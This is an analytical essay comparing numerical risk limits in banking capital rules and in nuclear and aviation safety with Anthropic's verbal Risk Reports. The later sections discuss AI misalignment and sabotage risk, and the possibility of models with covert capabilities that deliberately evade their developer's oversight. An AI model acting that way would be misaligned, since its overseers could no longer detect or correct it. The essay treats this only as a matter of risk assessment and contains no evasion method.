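The experts also work for the bank, which benefits from a low estimate. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009), a survey of 42 banks, found no consistent controls against bias in scenarios. US regulators, who required large banks to use the AMA, wanted models that relied mainly on recorded losses. *Bank Capital for Operational Risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015) describes a widespread belief in the industry that these regulators would let scenarios and control indicators raise a bank's required capital but never lower it. That made the result harder for banks to manipulate, but better controls could not lower a bank's required capital until they reduced its recorded losses, which could take many years.

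### Unstable within banks, incomparable between them

Ames and colleagues, two of whom worked for the consultancy Oliver Wyman, give an example from the records of an unnamed US bank. They fitted a lognormal distribution, another common choice, to the losses in one category. Many pairs of parameters fitted the data almost equally well. With the same assumption about how often losses occur, these pairs implied capital amounts that included $500 million, $1 billion and $5 billion. A small change in the data could change which pair fitted best, and therefore the capital implied. Statisticians often stabilise an estimate by giving less weight to extreme observations, but here those observations contain most of the information about the tail.

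Pooling data gave each bank more large losses to model, but it also made the bank's figures depend on other banks' losses. By 2015 the largest pool, run by the industry association ORX, held about 350,000 losses from 65 firms. When several banks paid large fines for rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, the fines could raise the modelled losses of banks that had never helped to set it. Because ORX removed names and descriptions to protect its members, those banks could not easily identify the entries and argue for removing them. It also mattered whether the rigging was classed as internal fraud or an improper business practice, because a large loss might have no visible effect on capital in one category and cause a huge increase in another.

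The results also varied between countries. In 2012, operational risk made up an average of 13% of the capital requirement at 16 large European, Australian and Canadian banks. At eight large US banks in 2014, the median was 24%, with a range of 16% to 32%. Some difference was to be expected because legal liability is greater in the United States, but Ames and colleagues thought that much more conservative approved models were a more likely explanation than US banks having twice the operational risk. If so, capital at a nominal 99.9% gave different amounts of protection in different countries. *Basel op risk modelling blow shifts focus to Pillar 2*, a Risk.net article, adds that figures fluctuated widely from quarter to quarter even within a single bank.

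The Basel Committee had expected practice to converge as banks gained experience. Its 2009 survey instead found that banks differed widely in the distributions they chose for loss size and in the weight they gave each of the four inputs. The Committee concluded that these differences raised questions about the consistency and reliability of the capital estimates.

### A formula in place of the model

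The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed removing the AMA. It cited the approach's complexity and the wide range of modelling practices, which had made banks' figures hard to compare and eroded confidence in their capital ratios. Central Banking's *Basel's '99.9% standard' for op risk is unreliable, says ORX chief* reports a more basic objection from Giulio Mignola, then chairman of ORX, who considered the standard fundamentally flawed and misleading because one or a few very large losses tend to dominate the data. The two criticisms are closely related, because when many models fit the data about equally well, banks with similar risks can reach very different figures without making a mistake.

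The Committee settled the replacement in December 2017. The current text, which BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, the Committee's host) publishes, calculates capital as

business indicator component × internal loss multiplier

The business indicator measures a bank's size from its interest, fees, trading results and similar items. The component is 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. For a bank with an indicator of €5 billion, it is €120 million + €600 million = €720 million. The multiplier then adjusts this for the bank's past losses:

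multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (15 × average annual loss / component)^0.8)

The average normally covers ten years. If the bank has lost an average of €48 million a year, 15 times that is €720 million, so the multiplier is exactly 1 and the bank needs €720 million. One extra loss of €480 million would double the average, raising the multiplier to 1.24 and the requirement to about €894 million. With no losses, the requirement would be about €390 million. The formula thus limits the effect of one large loss, whereas under the AMA such a loss could have multiplied the estimate several times.

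The drawback is that the formula takes little account of differences in risk. Past losses do not affect the requirement for banks with an indicator of €1 billion or less, unless the national supervisor decides otherwise, and a country can set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, as the EU and the UK have done. Careful and careless banks of the same size then need the same capital. The Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body, objected that this turns the rule into a tax that grows with the size of the bank. The EU's version has applied since January 2025, and the UK's will start in January 2027, according to ORX's *Prudential Regulation Authority confirms final Basel 3.1 rules*.

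Neither the bank nor its supervisor now has to calculate a 99.9% loss, although the number was used in developing the formula. *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (2016) explains that the Committee used the single-loss approximation to estimate 99.9% losses in a model that preceded the formula. The formula still carries some of the uncertainty in those estimates, but in the same form for everyone who uses it.

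### The case for keeping the models

The same paper argues that the Committee's proposed formula was itself unstable and insensitive to risk. The paper proposes instead to keep internal models and standardise how banks build them. Ames and colleagues had suggested two ways to do something similar. Regulators, who can see data from many banks, could fix the shape of the tail and let each bank adjust the scale to its own losses. Or banks could estimate a lower quantile, such as 95%, and regulators could multiply it by a set factor.

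In the Pareto example, the single-loss approximation, which is rougher at this level, gives a 95% figure of €34 million at an index of 1.5 and €200 million at an index of 1.0. These differ by a factor of about six, compared with more than 20 at 99.9%. But scaling the 95% figure up to the 99.9% figure takes a multiplier of about 14 in the first case and 50 in the second, so the regulator still has to guess the index. A common multiplier would make banks easier to compare, as the multiplier of three did for trading, but it would not show whether any of them held enough capital for a 1-in-1,000-year loss.

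The scenario work was useful regardless of the capital figure. Ames and colleagues report that when experts met to discuss how a severe loss might happen, they often found new ways to prevent it. Banks usually make such improvements only after a disaster. Embrechts and colleagues point out that no realistic capital charge would have saved Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995, and conclude that the only way to contain the largest operational losses is to improve control over their sources.

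Some banks have kept their models for these purposes. ORX's *Risk measurement modelling beyond AMA* (2024) found that many banks saw an opportunity to adapt them to day-to-day risk management. Many large banks also reused them for Pillar 2 of the Basel rules, under which a supervisor reviews each bank and can require capital beyond the standard formula. The model's estimate now informs the supervisor's judgement, whereas under the AMA it set the minimum capital requirement directly.

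## Nuclear and aviation safety: numerical limits on harm to the public

Nuclear and aviation regulators limit the probability of reactor accidents and plane crashes because capital can cover financial losses but cannot bring back people who are killed. Most of these limits apply to one kind of event, such as a person's death, damage to a reactor core or the loss of an aircraft, so nobody has to put a monetary value on every outcome first.

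### One-thousandth of everyday risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on numerical goals after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted. Until then, US regulators had checked that a plant could withstand a list of hypothetical accidents, without estimating the risk that remained. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an advisory committee proposed trial goals in 1980, and two workshops in 1981 brought together industry, universities and public interest groups. The Commission published a draft for comment in 1982, began a trial of a revised version in 1983 and adopted the final policy in August 1986.

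The policy contains two numerical limits:

- for an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents
- for people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes

Industry guidance converts these into yearly risks of 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million. The Commission chose 0.1% so that people living nearby would have no special cause for concern. It added that a higher figure would not necessarily be a significant risk. An industry association had suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the most exposed person. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute had suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, which is 200 times the figure for prompt death. The Commission compared reactor risks with everyday risks, but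 it still had to choose what fraction to allow.

Both limits concern an individual's risk, so they do not depend on how many people live near the plant. The advisory committee had proposed a separate limit for society, with extra weight on large accidents. It would have raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident with 1,000 deaths would count as about 4,000. The final policy does not include this weighting.

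### From deaths to damaged cores

To estimate deaths, an analyst has to model the weather, the evacuation and where people live. The NRC's staff wanted measures that depended mainly on the plant itself, and eventually settled on these:

| Event | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Failure of the containment building, once the core is damaged | 1 in 10 |
| Large release before people nearby can evacuate | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |

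The third is the product of the first two. The goal for prompt deaths is then met if a large early release would kill no more than 5% of the people within a mile, because 5% of 1 in 100,000 is 5 in 10 million.

The actual history was messier than this derivation. The core-damage figure of 1 in 10,000 was already in the advisory committee's 1980 proposal. The industry association supported it because it would limit accidents like Three Mile Island to about one every several decades across all the reactors it expected. The Commission left it out of the 1986 policy, then in 1990 called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". The 1986 policy also suggested a guideline of 1 in a million for any large release. The staff gave up trying to define "large" in 1993, after finding that the guideline was several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent.

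### Two boundaries in the UK

The UK's limits came out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. Its chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish its thinking on risk for discussion, according to an early edition of the assessment principles on the Office for Nuclear Regulation's website. The Executive did so in 1988 and revised its paper in 1992. It treated a member of the public's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The upper limit was close to the average risk of dying on the roads at the time. Between the two limits, the operator must reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

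ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, keeps both boundaries for accidents and also has a pair for accidents that kill 100 people or more, at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. The upper one is a quantile limit because it requires yearly deaths to stay below 100 with a probability of at least 99.999%. The limit on individual risk is closer to an average, because one accident that kills everybody near a site can add the same risk for someone living there as 100 accidents that each kill 1% of the people nearby.

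The wording has softened over time. Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles* reports that an earlier revision renamed the "Basic Safety Limit" a "Basic Safety Level" and recast the criteria as targets. ONR's latest consultation (2026) replaces "targets" with "risk indicators" and calls the lower boundary a "regulatory focus level", below which inspectors should not seek further improvements. A plant above the upper boundary can keep running if its operator shows that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term, though inspectors should also look for a plan to reduce the risk.

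Who should choose the numbers is still in dispute. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommended that ministers, not regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. In March 2026 the government told Parliament that an independent panel would review how regulators and industry interpret the framework. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* gives June as the panel's deadline, but ONR was still waiting for the findings in late July.

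### One in a billion per flight hour

In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues trace this figure to a 1988 document from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

The comparison behind it was with aviation's own record. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. European guidance explains that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one accident per 10 million hours from all system failures together. Since nobody could check that total until they had analysed every system, regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

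1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

According to the guidance, the figure of 100 was arbitrary. Regulators and manufacturers seem to have chosen the number largely between themselves, as a technical matter, without anything comparable to the NRC's public workshops.

Manufacturers cannot confirm such a rate by testing. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours, they would need about three billion hours without a failure. The world's jets fly roughly 60 million hours a year, so that would take the whole fleet about 50 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts. Two channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, provided they fail independently. But if 1% of failures disable both channels, both would fail together once in 10 million hours, which is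 100 times the limit. The calculation therefore depends heavily on an assumption of independence that is hard to test.

### Means, best estimates and 95/95

The estimated frequency of a very rare event usually spans a wide range, so a regulator has to decide which point in the range to compare with the limit. The NRC's 1986 policy uses the mean, the average of all the possible values weighted by how plausible each one is. The advisory committee had favoured the mean because it reflects some of the uncertainty, since a small chance that the true frequency is very high raises it. Means are also convenient because the mean frequencies of separate accidents add up to the mean for the plant, which is not generally true of percentiles.

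Two reactors can have the same mean even though analysts understand one much better than the other. The policy therefore also asks the staff to examine the range and its main causes, and to support the result with engineering arguments. In 1986, the committee complained that it could find no adequate guidance on how to include uncertainty in an actual decision.

A limit on the 95th percentile would specify the required confidence directly. It would also be stricter than the same limit on the mean whenever the 95th percentile is above the mean, as it usually is. However, the mean can exceed the limit even when the 95th percentile meets it, as in the earlier example of an assessor who is 95% sure.

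The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks for a realistic or best estimate of risk. The boundaries came from actual data on other industries, so a deliberately pessimistic estimate would make a nuclear plant look worse than those industries. But "best estimate" can also mean the most likely value, which leaves out the unlikely bad cases that raise a mean. ONR expects operators to allow for uncertainty through safety margins in the design and analysis. Aviation guidance likewise uses an average probability per flight hour and doesn't specify how confident the estimate must be.

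The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review guidance for reactor fuel sets both a quantile level and a confidence level for the estimate. Water normally carries heat away from a fuel rod, but if the rod gets too hot, a layer of steam can cover it and the rod may fail. Under this guidance, there should be a 95% probability (the quantile level), at 95% confidence, that the hottest rod avoids this in normal operation and expected disturbances. Manufacturers use experiments on electrically heated bundles of rods to support the claim that their fuel meets this standard.

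Engineers use the same "95/95" standard when they simulate a loss of cooling water. They can run the simulation 59 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time, and check that every result stays within the limit. If only 95% of possible results were within it, the chance of 59 passes would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

Fifty-nine runs without a failure give just over 95% confidence that at least 95% of results are acceptable. For the same confidence, a 99% quantile level takes 299 runs without a failure, and a 99.99% level takes about 30,000.

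As in the US nuclear waste rule, the confidence figure covers only the error from running the program a limited number of times, not mistakes in the program or its input ranges. The standard is workable partly because engineers can check the physics in a laboratory, and partly because its quantile level is modest. One overheated rod does not harm the public, because several other barriers remain.

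### Numbers beside engineering rules

None of these regulators relies on the calculated risk alone. In 1990, the Commission decided that uncertainties were too large for such numbers to serve as licensing standards, even though the sample of plants it had reviewed did better than the health goals. A US reactor must follow detailed rules on design and operation, and the goals help the NRC judge whether those rules are strict enough. Koessler and colleagues single this out as an unusual case of a regulator using risk thresholds indirectly.

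The numbers still affect decisions. When the NRC considers a new requirement for existing plants, it first asks whether the change would make a substantial difference to safety. A change that cuts the frequency of core damage by at least 1 in 10,000 a year clearly qualifies, and the staff then compare its costs and benefits. If a plant's core-damage frequency is already above 1 in 10,000 a year, the staff expect any change its owner proposes to lower that frequency or leave it the same.

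The main engineering rule is defence in depth, which requires several independent barriers between a fault and the public. The advisory committee gave a statistical reason for it in 1980. Earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures made the committee doubt that anyone could show with high confidence that fuel would melt much less often than once in 10,000 years. It therefore asked for a separate limit on releases after a melt, so that the safety case would not rest on one extreme probability. The matching rule in aviation is that no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. For software, developers follow stricter procedures where an error would do more harm, because nobody can reliably calculate the probability of a design error.

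In the UK, meeting the lower boundary is only part of the argument that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for a new reactor uses it this way, citing official guidance that it can be important support for the argument. ONR warns inspectors not to accept a short period of high risk just because it averages out over a longer one. Otherwise, an operator could run a dangerous operation for a week and still meet a yearly limit.

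The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and relied on security measures instead. A similar gap would be more serious for AI models, because deliberate misuse is one of the main concerns.

Critics doubt the existing estimates of accident probability. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, points to the Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee, which have the same design and owner. In the original calculations, an accident at Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah, but recalculation cut the ratio to two. Such a large correction is a good reason to distrust small differences between plants, though it matters less if the purpose is to find a plant's weakest points.

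The NRC's newest licensing rule, Part 53, gives risk calculations a larger role. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) says applicants must demonstrate both defence in depth and an appropriate level of safety based on comprehensive risk metrics. Applicants propose these metrics and the matching performance objectives themselves, according to Mondaq's *Navigating nuclear what Part 53 previews for future rulemakings*. This flexibility suits unfamiliar designs, for which core damage may not be a meaningful event, but it could make reactors harder to compare.

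### Predictions and the operating record

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the US benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, about two cores should have suffered severe damage. Leaving aside some smaller early accidents, five have: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. If reactors failed independently at the benchmark rate, the chance of five or more would be about 5%. However, a single tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors, so it is fairer to count three accidents, and the chance of three or more is about 32%.

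The record is therefore compatible with an average of 1 in 10,000, but hard to reconcile with 1 in 100,000, which would give only about a 0.1% chance of three accidents. The average covers very different reactors, including the Chernobyl type, which had no Western-style containment building. The record can't confirm the much lower figures that designers calculate for new reactors, because those reactors have run for too few years.

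Before the Fukushima accident, Japanese risk studies had concentrated on failures inside the plant, and the main error was in what they left out. The site's defences assumed a tsunami of about six metres, but the one that arrived was about 14 metres high. It flooded most of the backup generators together, so having several gave little protection, and a more precise estimate of equipment failures would not have helped. The owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but postponed action while it sought further study.

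The Fukushima accident also exposed a gap in how the US goal measures harm. Three reactor cores melted and more than 150,000 people left their homes, but radiation caused no known prompt deaths, the kind that the goal limits. The NRC's staff had noted in 1997 that Chernobyl showed how serious land contamination could be, but the Commission never added a goal for it. After Fukushima, it decided in 2013 only to update its cost-benefit guidance.

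Aviation's overall record is much better. Large jets now have about one fatal accident from any cause in several million flights, which is broadly consistent with the target of one system-related accident per 10 million hours. The Boeing 737 MAX was a severe exception. Two crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the fleet had made just over half a million flights. That is roughly one crash per million flight hours, or about 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

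In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. Major failures have a looser limit of one in 100,000 flight hours, and the ban on catastrophic single failures does not apply to them. Boeing misjudged how pilots would react and so put the failure in the wrong class, which meant that the one-in-a-billion criterion never constrained the design.

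After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate. Before the MAX returned to service in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once each time they indicated a stall.

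## Anthropic's Risk Reports: risk levels stated in words

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rates the risk of catastrophe from its models with words such as "low" and "very low". It publishes the ratings every three to six months in Risk Reports, in which it also explains why it considers the risk justified. Readers have to decide what "low" means before they can compare a rating with a limit. Nuclear and aviation regulators also rely on judgement, but they state limits as numbers, such as 1 in 10,000, which anyone can compare with an estimate.

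### From acceptable levels to strong arguments

The reports are part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that Anthropic introduced in September 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The policy listed capability thresholds and matched each with a set of safeguards, but it did not define an acceptable level as a probability. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical degree to make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect the model against persistent attempts at misuse and against theft by non-state attackers. If staff could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, they had to treat the model as having crossed it.

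This resembles the indirect use of risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues preferred, except that Anthropic has not published a risk threshold to start from. A reader could check whether Anthropic had followed its own procedure, but could not tell whether it was aiming for a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this system in February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps Version 3.0's structure and separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" at each threshold. For the weapons threshold, the argument is that using or stealing a developer's models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

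Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic therefore will not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. The recommendations bind Anthropic mainly when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it also has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make the strong argument. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs.

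Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's rewrite of the policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He says the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility.

The new standard is also no more precise than the old one. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a small group causing a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%. The chance has doubled but risen by only a tenth of a percentage point, so two careful assessors could disagree about whether the group is now "significantly" more likely to succeed.

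The numbers in the policy describe capabilities and the pace of research. For instance, Anthropic will consider AI research automated if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause. In the policy's example, better algorithms and more computing power together give a ninefold gain in a normal year, so double the pace is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. The July revision covers cases where AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. If progress would have fallen to threefold a year without the tools and they keep it at ninefold, they have doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the threshold is not met because the overall pace is unchanged.

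### Who decides that the risk is justified

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft each report. After an internal review, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it should go ahead. They then share the decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

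Each report must contain a risk-benefit determination, which explains whether and why the models' benefits justify their risks. Unlike a fixed risk tolerance, this test allows the acceptable risk to rise as models become more useful. British nuclear regulators also weigh the cost of safety measures against their benefit, but they do so below a stated upper limit on risk, which Anthropic's test lacks. Anthropic also estimates the benefits itself and earns its revenue from the models.

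The policy treats marginal risk separately. A developer argues from marginal risk when it says that its models add relatively little to the danger that other models create anyway. Suppose existing models create a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year and a new one would raise it to 2.1%. Its developer could fairly describe the increase as small. But if ten developers reason this way and each adds 0.1 percentage points, the chance rises to 3%.

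Anthropic may use this argument when the risk from the whole industry is high, but its published report must then also compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, so it cannot report only its own small share of the risk.

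### Ratings that moved and ratings that did not

Anthropic kept rating the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, as "very low" even after judging that the risk had risen. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk of a model contributing substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The first full report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, also put the risk at "very low". In April, after building a more capable model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

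Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low" in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents but acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

If "very low" means anything under 1%, the risk could grow a hundredfold, from 0.005% to 0.5%, without changing the rating, while a rise from 0.9% to 1.1% would change it. A reader who sees only the words cannot tell whether April or August brought a large or a small change in risk.

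The August report also corrected an earlier judgement. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not cover the company's contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic was therefore unaware of a gap that was still open when it assessed the risk of weapons misuse in its February report. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic retrospectively revised that assessment, although neither this rating nor the one for misalignment was above "low" after the revision.

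A numerical estimate in February would also have left out the gap, as the Japanese risk studies before Fukushima underweighted tsunamis. But correcting that estimate from, say, 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000 would have shown how much the filters mattered. Contractors are presumably a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the true effect may have been small. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of these reports but now welcomes them because they disclose much that Anthropic could have withheld.

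### Multiplying words

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides misalignment risk into three main kinds. For each kind, it in effect multiplies the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm expected from it, and the probability that safeguards fail to prevent that harm. The table gives the ratings. Anthropic rates the chance that safeguards succeed, so the last column reverses Anthropic's wording to show the chance that they fail.

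| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Expected harm | Probability that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, across most situations | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and severe, in particular situations | Combined with expected harm | Low | Low |

Neither the policy nor the report's headline claims tie any of these words to a number. The consequences are easiest to see with three probabilities that are each "low". Suppose that a reader takes "low" to mean anything from 1% to 10%. The product then lies between

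0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in a million

and

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000

With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the first result passes by a factor of 100 and the second fails by a factor of ten. These extremes are unlikely if the three probabilities vary independently, because a high one will often offset a low one, but the range is still wide. If each probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale, 95% of the products lie between about 1 in 290,000 and 1 in 3,400.

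Breaking an argument into steps is usually good practice because critics can identify the step they doubt. With verbal ratings, however, every extra factor rated "low" makes the full range ten times wider.

Independence is also doubtful here. The report's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. Much of the later argument depends on this claim. If a model could hide its behaviour, Anthropic would have less reason to believe that severe misalignment is absent or to expect its safeguards to catch the results.

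Suppose that this first claim is 90% likely to be true. If it is true, each of three later probabilities is 5%, and if it is false, each is 50%. On average, each probability is then 9.5%, which still counts as "low". Multiplying the averages gives about 1 in 1,200. The correct calculation multiplies within each case first:

0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.5³ ≈ 1.3%, or about 1 in 80

The correct figure is about 15 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the first claim is false. Aircraft engineers face the same problem when one fault can disable two channels they had treated as independent.

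The middle factor raises a further difficulty because it is an expected harm, which is an average. An expected harm of ten deaths could mean ten near-certain deaths or a 1 in 100 million chance of a billion deaths. A rating of "low" does not distinguish between these cases, as a quantile limit would.

### How readers interpret verbal probabilities

Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, discovered the problem in 1951. His office had warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent put the chance of an attack at about 65%, higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%.

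The best-known experiments concern the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines its probability terms numerically. In its 2007 assessment, "very likely" meant above 90% and "very unlikely" meant below 10%. In 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked 223 people what probabilities sentences from the panel's reports conveyed. The answers differed from the official definitions, even among people who could look them up. A later study by Budescu and colleagues, in 24 countries and 17 languages, found that readers generally placed the probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers' estimates were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the numerical range.

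Words can therefore make a risk sound larger than the writer intended, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean a probability closer to 50%. Thomas Wallsten and colleagues showed in 1986 that people also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it describes an event they already consider common. So an engineer who sees models misbehave every day may read the same rating differently from a politician who has never seen it.

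These studies mostly tested ordinary readers and words such as "likely", whereas a Risk Report is also written for specialists and uses "low". Still, the climate panel's scale shows how wide a range of probabilities Anthropic's wording allows. On that scale "likely" begins at 66%, so safeguards that are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe could fail about a third of the time. Severe misalignment that is "very unlikely" could have a probability of nearly 10%. If "somewhat likely" means only slightly more than an even chance, the safeguards against severe misalignment could fail almost half the time, and the probability that it occurs and the safeguards fail would be nearly 5%. Anthropic may well have much smaller figures in mind, but its wording is also consistent with these.

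Adopting the panel's scale would not solve the problem, because its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, including both the 1 in 200 used in European insurance law and the one in a billion used in aviation. A verbal scale for catastrophes would need several categories below 1%.

### What METR agreed with

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. It has tended to accept the rating but question the argument for it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a separate report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

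They were more critical of the February Risk Report's section on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accepts that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but concludes that the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR agreed partly because of information that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. This is reasonable evidence about a capability that users would probably notice, but Anthropic did not have this evidence when it decided to release the model.

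For the August report, METR examined two sections under different conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes that METR doubts the methodology but agrees that the risk is low.

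METR had far more access for the section on automated research, including extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because capability is only a proxy for risk.

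Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but it noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

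It is also easier to agree on a word than on a number. If a company thinks a risk is 1 in 1,000 and its reviewer thinks it is 1 in 50, both might call it low. A reader would then think the reviewer had independently confirmed the company's estimate, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of 20.

### Anthropic's reasons for avoiding fixed limits

Anthropic says on its website that the Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but its policy contains no numerical limit on risk and does not discuss whether to adopt one. The policy does explain why its thresholds and safeguards are not more specific. Anthropic argues that AI is developing too rapidly for it to specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be necessary. It found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid and prefers to specify what a developer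 should have to argue. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and would like third parties to judge the arguments.

Anthropic's first policy set a numerical safety margin, under which a model had to remain short of a dangerous capability even after a sixfold increase in effective computing power. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to predict such margins with confidence, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended more recent changes to the policy as necessary flexibility, according to Mowshowitz.

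These are good reasons not to commit to fixed tests. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning they could no longer distinguish between strong models. The same reasons are weaker against a fixed limit on harm, because a limit such as a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a million deaths means the same thing whichever tests a company uses to estimate the risk, and it can stay in place while the tests improve.

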